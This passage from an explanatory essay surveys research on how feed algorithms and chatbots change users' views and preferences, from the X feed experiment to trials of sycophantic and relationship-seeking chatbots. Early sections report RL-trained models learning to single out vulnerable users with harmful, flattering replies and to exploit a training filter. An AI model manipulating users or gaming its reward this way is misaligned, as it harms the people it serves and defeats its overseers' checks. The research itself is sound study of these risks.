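Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, then trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in all the settings except booking. They made half of the simulated users vulnerable and measured how much more harmful the replies to those users became. Larger models were less harmful in therapy talk (the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84) but more harmful in action advice (0.81) and politics (0.72).

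To find out why, they changed the action-advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger model size and greater harm. The link came close to the one in therapy talk only after they also explicitly described users' vulnerability and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting a validation-seeking tone and exploiting it.

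Eshuijs and colleagues used a training method that compares five replies to the same prompt, so it mostly reinforces things the model already tends to write. KTO, as Williams and colleagues used it, selects the best ten of 160 conversations, which can include a rare harmful reply. This difference may be why safety training gave some protection in therapy conversations, where two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. The protection was hard to predict. Three of the Qwen models showed no targeting at the start, but the one with 4 billion parameters ended up more harmful than two smaller ones. Eshuijs and colleagues also used simulated users, and all their models were far smaller than today's leading assistants.

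Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically why a model's starting habits matter. In their idealised form of training, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing gets a reward 1 higher than correcting the user. With β = 1, agreement rises to about 40%, and with β = 2 to about 65%. If the model had started by agreeing 0.1% of the time, β = 1 would raise the rate only to 0.27%. Safety training that makes a harmful reply very rare therefore gives real protection, but a large enough β can overcome it.

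They also measured how often reward models, the programs that score replies in place of human raters, favour agreement. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false claim, and they prove how small the penalty can be and still keep agreement from increasing. But this method requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes much as it exploited the filter's in the booking setting.

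### Ratings from real people

Human ratings may favour agreement less than this suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between two replies. People chose the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

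These averages combine very different results. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people who rate replies to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they may share the mistake in the prompt. The contrast fits that idea, though the two collections differ in many other ways. A weak average preference is also poor evidence about targeting, since 2% of raters would barely affect the average.

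In a separate test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points, with no further training. Notes about a user can thus make a model more agreeable even if it hasn't been trained on that user's ratings.

Some evidence suggests that users approve of conversations that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations flagged for "disempowerment potential", such as a risk of distorting the user's view of reality. Those with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than conversations overall. The comparison doesn't show that the risky content caused the higher rate, but a model trained on these ratings could learn to produce more of that content.

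Han and colleagues tested two versions of Meta's assistant trained to earn heart reactions from users. The version that earned 28% more hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The model used to predict hearts gave low scores to proper refusals, because users seldom reward them. Filtering that model's training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward, but safety scores still fell.

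The *CharacterFlywheel* team used predicted thumbs-ups only as one of several scores for choosing training examples, and decided against making them a direct target for reinforcement learning, partly because another reward model had failed. That model scored version 12 of the chatbot above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9% in the live trial. The team now aims to keep such win rates below 65%. A fall in engagement can reveal tricks that users tire of, but it can't reveal flattery that keeps them talking.

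Targeting would be hard to detect from hearts or engagement. Hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, where some users may well be vulnerable. But Han and colleagues broke these results down by type of conversation, and a change affecting only 2% of users would be hard to see in those figures.

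## What experiments on people have measured

Only experiments on people can show what a feed or an assistant does to its users, because simulations show what training can do to a model. Researchers assign participants at random to different versions of a system, so the groups are alike on average at the start. The baseline group keeps the ordinary version or goes without the system. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance is an effect of the system. The result is an average, so it does not identify which people changed because of the system and which would have changed anyway.

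The meaning of an effect depends on what the researchers recorded. Almost all the evidence so far concerns exposure (what people saw), choice (what they clicked, followed or picked) and opinion (what they said in a survey), over periods from a single conversation to six months. To establish a lasting preference, researchers would also have to find out what people choose once the system has stopped influencing them.

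### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological "Following" feed of posts from accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Before the study, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the study could test both switching the algorithm on for people who had been doing without it and switching it off for people who were used to it.

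The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the people who switched and those who stayed on their old feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
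| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. The switching-off experiment had about 3,760 participants and the other had only about 1,200, so a small sample does not explain the lack of an effect from switching off.

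Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations towards more conservative views, which would take someone from the middle of the range of opinion to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and affective polarisation (the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one) did not change in either experiment. These attitudes may be too settled to change in seven weeks. The changes in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

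### Why switching off does not undo switching on

Gauthier and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people keep following accounts the algorithm introduced them to. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see in each feed, algorithmic and chronological. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while those from news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones.

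As an invented example, suppose a user follows 45 accounts that each post once a day, and the algorithm leads her to follow five activists who post as often. If she goes back to the chronological feed, a tenth of her posts will come from those activists. The extension recorded a change of this kind. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm ended up with 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed on the chronological feed. This comparison rests on the small group who used the extension, and for those assigned to the algorithm, it concerns what they would have seen if they had switched back.

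The study recorded exposure, choice and opinion together. It did not show that any preference lasted, because participants answered the final survey while still on their assigned feeds. A follow stays in place until the user reverses it, but people may keep following an activist without caring much about the account.

The two groups may also have differed from the start, because random assignment made users comparable within each experiment but not across the two. Users of the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were slightly older and more likely to have a college education. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry. But people who change the default may also, for example, care more about controlling what they see, and the researchers did not measure that.

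This asymmetry helps to explain a well-known null result. During the 2020 US election, Andy Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments with Meta limited reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements, and also found no effect on political attitudes.

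Guess and colleagues found no effect when they switched off the algorithm for people who already used it, and Gauthier and colleagues found the same. An algorithm could still influence people mainly when they first encounter it, with the accounts they then follow keeping that influence going. Experiments in which people left Facebook fit this explanation, because leaving also removes the accounts they followed. Leaving reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In a 2020 experiment, it lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, although the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

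Researchers in these studies did not turn on a Facebook algorithm for people who had never used it, so the explanation remains untested on Facebook. The platforms and years also differ, and X's owner may have had different aims for its feed. Still, the result suggests that a common test, removing a feature from existing users and checking whether their views change, can miss changes the feature has already caused.

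### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five algorithms, most of them designed to reduce hostility between political camps, whereas switching between two existing feeds tests whatever mix of content they contain. Participants installed a browser extension that altered their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, and a control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, and the analysis covered 9,386 people.

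Two of the five algorithms reordered posts. One favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the other did the same but also ranked insults and moral outrage lower. A third added articles from 95 news sources across the political spectrum. The remaining two replaced political posts, one with posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and the other with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value.

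Across all five algorithms, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, which narrowed the gap by about 1.5 points on a 100-point warmth scale. Two algorithms had significant effects individually. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, and promoting constructive posts while demoting hostile ones reduced it by 0.042. Promoting constructive posts alone had no significant effect, but the result was not statistically distinguishable from that of also demoting hostile posts.

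The changes in use were also small. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly in the groups that saw added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. There was no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence.

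Stray and colleagues chose ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. With ten outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, there would be an average of one false positive in every two such trials even if nothing had any effect. Two other experiments make the result on polarisation more believable. Piccardi and colleagues narrowed the same gap in warmth by 2.1 points in ten days by moving hostile political posts down people's X feeds. Levy narrowed it by about 1 point by asking people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side.

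The main outcomes in this experiment were opinions and time spent, and many participants had much less than six months of exposure. The analysis included anyone who kept the extension for at least a week and answered at least one survey. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people's phones still showed the ordinary feeds, which probably made the effects smaller. Stray and colleagues call the changes sustainable because a platform could run such an algorithm indefinitely. That does not show that people would stay less hostile after the algorithm was removed.

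### When one person's clicks reorder another's list

A feed can also change what people choose because one user's behaviour affects what others see. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues tested this in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), with hundreds of people recruited online. Each participant saw a ranked list of news articles, clicked on one and could then "highlight" it, similar to liking or sharing a post. The clicks changed the ranking that later participants saw. Each article and each participant had a political position from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right).

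In the neutral version, a click added 1 to an article's popularity, highlighted or not, and everybody saw the same ranking. In the engagement version, a highlighted click added 101, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants each had a separate ranking that ignored the other groups' clicks. Participants with more extreme views highlight more often, and one of their highlights outweighs a hundred plain clicks by moderates on the same side. The articles these participants favour move up, and moderates then click on them more, partly because people tend to click on whatever is near the top.

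In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, the engagement version led participants to click on more extreme articles and widened the gap between what the left and the right read. The experiment changed the rewards for highlighting and the degree of personalisation together, so the researchers could separate their effects only in the accompanying simulations. They measured participants' choices, not their opinions, and each person took part only briefly. A moderate whose tastes had not changed could still have contributed to the result by clicking on the top item of a list that other people had rearranged.

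### One conversation with a flattering assistant

An assistant can influence people by siding with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often models do this. They gave eleven leading models 2,000 posts in which people had asked a Reddit forum whether they behaved badly and the forum had decided that they did. On average, the models approved of the writer's actions in 51% of these cases.

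In three subsequent experiments, 2,405 participants in the United States each had a single encounter with sycophantic or critical advice. In two, people imagined being in someone else's conflict and read one reply. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns talking to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own past. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received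 sycophantic advice.

These judgements were the same whether the advice had a warm or a machine-like tone, and whether people were told it came from a human or an AI system. In the live chats, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher and were about 13% more inclined to return to that chatbot. They also considered the sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots equally objective (Stanford University, 2026). Positive ratings from these users would therefore have rewarded the chatbot that made them less willing to make amends.

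These experiments measured opinions and intentions within minutes of the advice, so they can't show whether anyone later failed to apologise. The size of the effects also depends on the comparison, because the experiments compared a flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what the user had done. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Suppose people who got no advice would rate themselves 4.5 out of 7 on average. A 1-point gap between the two chatbots' users could mean that flattery raised the rating to 5.5, that criticism lowered it to 3.5, or that each moved it by half a point.

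In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) later compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one by having 1,099 people discuss conflicts in a single conversation. The sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than the neutral one did. The questions differed from those Cheng and colleagues asked, so the results don't contradict each other, but it remains unclear how much of the earlier gap came from criticism making people more self-critical.

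Political opinions can shift in a similar way. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments, one with 1,183 participants, in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that disagreed with people made their attitudes less extreme and less certain.

### Three weeks of advice

The main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, because agreement could do harm in such cases. All the chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4o, and none remembered earlier conversations.

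Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. People still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. These ratings are among the closest measures of preference in any of these experiments, because they show which source of advice people said they would turn to. The difference appeared early and persisted for the three weeks, with no sign that it was still growing at the end. The researchers did not check whether it lasted after the conversations stopped.

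People with the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. A statistical analysis suggested that they were less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did. The gap in feeling understood was 0.13 points in the sycophantic group, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. This analysis relies on associations within the groups, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups.

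People with the sycophantic chatbot did not differ from the neutral group on three of the four main outcomes. They felt no less understood by other humans, were no less humble about their own opinions and did not rate themselves more highly against the average person. They did have lower social satisfaction, on a measure that was exploratory but registered in advance. The results are therefore evidence of a small change in where people would look for advice, and weaker evidence of wider harm.

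In a separate experiment, 500 people had a three-turn conversation with each of the three kinds of chatbot, without knowing which was which, and then picked one to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it often said that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice. Because the conversations were so short, the choices reflect first impressions.

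### Repetition and personalisation

Commercial assistants increasingly remember their users, which could make the assistants more influential. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested this with 992 people, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's personality and life, and the third's had no personal information.

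With each session, participants in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and described the conversations as more intimate. None of these trends differed significantly between groups, although people clearly noticed the personalisation. Personalisation also had no significant effect on how many impossible suggestions they accepted from the chatbot in a final test, or on how much they regretted sharing information.

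After the first session, both groups with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice than the group without one, the opposite of the expected effect. The gap narrowed for people whose chatbot had their questionnaire profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them before they have got to know it. But the chatbot with a memory had no earlier session to draw on in the first session, so its instructions to personalise may have caused the effect in that group.

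The chatbot's memory may have affected people's behavior without their noticing. The number of personal details in people's messages rose faster when the chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, but these people did not describe their conversations as more intimate than people whose chatbot had no summaries. This result was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for the many comparisons they made.

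By the end of the trial, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. They had also become more accepting of people who seek friendship from chatbots or share intimate information with them. These are opinions, measured over less than a week. Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so the changes over time do not come from a randomised comparison. Repeated conversations are a plausible cause, but repeated questionnaires and the order of the topics could have contributed too. There is firmer evidence that adding memory or a profile made little difference to most outcomes.

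### Liking it less and wanting it more

Another experiment did include a comparison with people who used a chatbot only once. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied chatbots that act as if they want a relationship with the user, for example by expressing emotions or claiming to have had their own experiences. They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it generated text. They multiplied the pattern by a "dose" that ranged from −1 to 1. Larger doses made the model friendlier, and negative doses made it colder.

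In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had fallen by about 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones had risen by 0.19. Most participants in an experiment on first impressions would have preferred a relationship-seeking version, and a model trained on their ratings would have scored those versions higher, even though most of the advantage disappeared within a month.

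Attachment, however, grew over the month. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. These ratings averaged 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions, and they rose in every group, slightly faster with those versions. Yet participants came to feel less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence.

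The researchers also tracked each person's ratings over time and found that 23% showed both rising sadness at parting and falling enjoyment. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version rather than a cold one, one extra person would show this pattern. The ratings came from surveys over four weeks and don't amount to a diagnosis of addiction.

The strongest evidence of a changed preference is that people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, by almost 6 points out of 100. Kirk and colleagues had asked the same question before the trial and adjusted for the answers. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the question again a month later, and the version they had used made no significant difference. The contrast suggests that repetition matters, but the researchers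 did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other. The results also cover only what people said they wanted, because nobody tracked whether they went on to use companion chatbots.

After four weeks with a relationship-seeking version, people were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems really are conscious, and they saw their chatbot more as a friend and less as a tool. Greater interest in AI companionship could therefore partly reflect a new belief about what a chatbot is. The trial did not separate changes in belief from changes in preference.

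Increasing the behaviour did not always increase its effect. Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a dose of about 0.5, and the friendliest version put some people off. A test that compared only the two extremes would have missed this peak. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. The median model from 2025 scored 0.28, and commercial models were already approaching the dose with the largest effect.

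A month of talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot did not measurably improve or harm people's emotional health or social lives. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had no effect on these outcomes or on how much people liked it, as in the Google DeepMind trial. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics. A comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests that this was because the political conversations helped people, not because the emotional ones harmed them.

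### From weeks to years

Many people have used the same feed for a decade, and assistants may become just as familiar, but a short trial can support very different forecasts of the effects of such long use. In the X experiment, the index of political opinion moved by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. At that rate, the shift would reach about 0.9 after a year, enough to take someone from the median to above the 80th percentile. If the whole effect came from the first few accounts that people followed, it would stay at 0.12 or fade. The researchers measured these opinions only once, at the end, so their data fit either forecast.

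Repeated measurements help but do not settle the matter. In the trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, people at first found these versions more engaging than the cold ones, but the difference shrank by about 0.36 points per session. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would disappear after a little over six weeks, and people would then start to find the cold versions more engaging. It is just as possible that the ratings would level off. In the advice trial, a difference appeared early and then stayed about the same.

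A trial that lasted for years would face practical problems. In the three-week advice trial, about 16% of the people with chatbots did not complete all 12 sessions. If people kept dropping out at that rate, only about 5% would remain after a year, and they would probably be unusual. Finding a baseline would also become harder. Most participants in the X experiment had already been using the algorithmic feed, and their opinions may have shifted before the researchers first surveyed them. As assistants spread, fewer people will have never used one, and those people will differ from everyone else in other ways.

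The systems also change. X can alter its algorithm at any time without telling researchers, and the assistant trials used models that are older, and in some cases much smaller, than today's leading ones. A five-year study would describe products that were no longer in use by the time it was finished.

Most of these experiments also changed the system for only a few thousand people. If a whole platform adopted one of the algorithms from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, journalists, politicians and other people who post there might write differently to suit it. Stray and colleagues expect that this would strengthen the effect. A trial of individual users can't test that, because their friends and the people they follow still write posts to suit the old algorithm.

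The assistant trials also left out the learning that rewards a system for influencing its users. The researchers fixed each chatbot's behaviour in advance and did not retrain it on what participants liked. None of the experiments in this section followed real people as they used an assistant that kept learning from them while changing what they wanted.

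## Why intent and effects are hard to separate

There is an argument that makers' intentions are a poor way to predict how a learning system will affect its users. People often judge a system by those intentions when nobody has measured its effects. For example, a video site meant to recommend good films seems safer than one meant to keep people watching all night.

1. Any selection of items or answers influences the person who sees it.
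2. Training favours whatever raises the score.
3. The score does not record the route by which it rose.
4. So no option is free of influence (from 1).
5. So neither the designer's stated aim nor the training objective is enough to predict which effects will follow (from 2 and 3).

Premise 1 is a modest claim, so it is easy to accept. In the slides for their 2022 paper on preference manipulation, Ashton and Franklin state that all environments influence behaviour, but some more than others. Conclusion 4 therefore rules out a neutral feed, but not one whose influence is too small to matter.

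Premise 2 needs qualifying, because a learner can fail to discover an incentive or find it too hard to exploit. Training favours a score-raising behaviour only if the learner tries it and the training then credits it for the higher score.

The step to conclusion 5 also assumes that there is more than one way to raise the score. Consider a program scored on the share of sums it gets right, checked against known answers. It can hardly do well except by adding correctly, so the objective is a good guide to its behaviour. But a click or a thumbs-up depends on the person as well as the item, and a change in either can produce one. On the imaginary site with 100 users, accuracy reached 80% whether the less predictable users left or changed their tastes. A designer who trains a feed on watch time can foresee that people will probably watch more, but can't tell from the objective whether this will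 be because the videos are better or because people find it harder to stop.

### What behaviour alone can show

Ashton and Franklin doubt that anyone can tell from records of what users did how a system's predictions improved, because each of their three explanations for the improvement could leave the same records.

Suppose a woman clicks on one in five of the cycling clips her feed recommends in January, and three in five in June. The feed may have learned which cycling clips she enjoys, such as mountain descents rather than race reports. She may have grown fonder of cycling. Or she may have noticed that the feed gets worse whenever she skips a clip, and now opens cycling clips out of habit to prevent that.

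| What happened | Clicks on recommended cycling clips | Clicks on cycling clips picked at random | Choosing cycling away from the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feed learned her taste | Rise | No change | No change |
| Her taste changed | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| The feed taught her a habit | Rise | Rise | No change |

If the company records only clicks on its own recommendations, it can't tell the three cases apart. To separate the first from the others, engineers would have to fill some places in the feed with randomly chosen clips, in both January and June. They would have to observe her away from the feed to separate the other two. And if her taste did change, they would need a baseline to establish whether the feed was responsible.

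Ashton and Franklin say in their slides that it is impossible to know whether a system is doing a good job or has altered its users. In their paper's abstract, they say only that this becomes difficult, which is more accurate because the right extra data can distinguish the two cases. A company may not be eager to collect such data. Ashton and Franklin also point out in the slides that changes in users' preferences, though often unintended, tend to suit a system's owners because they make users more predictable.

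### Designers, users and systems

"Intent" can mean several things here. A designer's intent is what the people who build or sell a system want it to do. A user's intent is what she wants from the system, which may include being influenced, as when she asks a feed to get her interested in mathematics. A system's intent, if it has any, depends on how the program produces its behaviour.

A system's effects can differ from what its designers intended. Meta's researchers wanted replies that people would love, and their assistant learned to say goodbye too often. Autoplay can work without learning anything, so the only intent behind it may be its designers'. In the therapy conversations of Williams and colleagues, the model gave some simulated users the encouragement they wanted while steering them towards harm.

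*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several ways to attribute an intention to an AI system, based on what its designers intended, what the product is for, what the user intended, or what effect was foreseeable. These methods can give four different answers for the same content feed. Its engineers may have meant to entertain people, the business may exist to hold attention for advertisers, and the user may have wanted ten minutes of distraction, while anyone could have foreseen that the user would lose the evening to it. The last method replaces intention with foreseeability of harm, as in negligence law.

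### Manipulation without a designer's intent

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, ask what it could mean to call a system manipulative when its designers did not intend it to manipulate anyone. They find four elements in existing definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

Researchers can check whether a system has an incentive to change its users by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show how the system's decisions affect other things and, through them, its reward. If a path runs from a decision through the user's preferences to the reward, the system has an incentive to control those preferences. It may never act on that incentive, so an incentive alone does not amount to manipulation.

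Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition makes no claim about consciousness. It is meant to exclude flukes, such as a harmful message that a program in training tries at random and never repeats. Hal Ashton's definition, one of those they review, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. Foresight is hard to check in a language model, because its expectations aren't written down anywhere that engineers can easily read.

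Another approach is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether the system adapts. Williams and colleagues did something similar with their notes about favourite colours, which the model learned to use in choosing its targets. The model's behaviour looks more systematic than accidental, although it adapted during training and not within a conversation.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if she is aware of it and agrees to it, and coercion if she is aware of it but does not agree. It is less clear what she has to be unaware of. Most people know that a feed makes recommendations, but few know how. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. If a company announces that its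 feed maximises watch time, the objective is arguably no longer hidden, even if users don't know how the feed pursues it. The same feed could then be manipulative under one definition but not the other.

Establishing harm, the last element, requires comparing how the person fared with how they would otherwise have fared, and judging which changes are bad. Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would include software that arranges mathematics exercises to help students learn more, since it is meant to change what students believe.

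Under most of these definitions, manipulation is distinct from influence. A chatbot could try to manipulate someone and fail. Conversely, in the drift model of Kalimeris and colleagues, mild tastes became extreme although the program had no incentive to change anyone, so a definition that requires incentive or intent would not count this as manipulation. Showing that a system does not manipulate its users therefore doesn't show that it leaves their preferences unchanged.

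### Neither misuse nor accident

People who study AI risk often divide harms into misuse, in which someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways. A feed that changes its users' tastes fits neither category well. Nobody used it for a bad purpose, and it didn't malfunction, because it raised the score it was designed to raise.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt pressure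 to impress a new chief executive, and better software would not have removed that pressure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend adding a structural perspective on how a technology and its surroundings shape people's incentives. The underlying assumption is that changing one person's behaviour would often leave the risk about the same. This seems plausible for feeds. A more careful engineer might improve one version, but the company would still retrain on what users click, and its rivals would still compete for those users' time.

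The structural perspective can also make it too easy to blame nobody. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarks that "structural" suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Shah adds that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another commenter places negligent harms, which nobody intends, between accident and misuse. Unwanted influence on users counts as negligent if the company had reason to expect it and did not check.

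### Reply 1: engineers can remove the incentive

Even if engineers can't predict every effect, they may be able to stop a system from gaining by changing its users. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to do this. It calls part of a system's environment "delicate" if it is hard to write a suitable reward for that part and easy to harm it deliberately, as with a person's political beliefs. The method doesn't require anyone to decide which beliefs users ought to hold.

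For each action, the training program estimates how the delicate part, here the user's state, would have developed under some default action. It then works out what the action would score if the user's state had developed that way and everything else had responded normally. In simplified notation, ordinary training compares actions by U(a, Z(a)), where a is the action, Z(a) is the user's state after it, and U is the total score. The path-specific objective uses U(a, Z(ā)) instead, where ā is the default action, so the comparison excludes any gain that depends on having changed the user.

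Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way takes too much time, so it earns only 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training leads the agent to push the person and collect 10 points. The path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person were still there, so the short way earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person has fallen in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

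The same calculation would protect Bob, who comes to believe in conspiracy theories after his first exposure to them. If it uses his original tastes throughout, showing him conspiracy theories four times scores −400 instead of 200, so the system does better by leaving him alone. But if a friend converted him first and the calculation started from his new tastes, the system would show him conspiracy theories, much as the agent takes the short way once it is clear.

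Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the toy news recommender of Krueger and colleagues. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty to the site, on the view that a company may fairly earn loyalty with good service. They tried three defaults:

- Interests develop as they would under random recommendations.
- Each user's favourite topic gains slightly at every step.
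- Interests stay at their starting values.

All three reduced the drift in interests by a similar amount, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it in the end.

The drift did not stop, however. Even a program that recommended topics at random changed the simulated users, because they became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate programs sped up the drift by showing users the same topics more often, though they had no incentive to cause it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove that it is stable. A system that recommends the articles a user finds most interesting can radicalise her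 if those articles also happen to have that effect.

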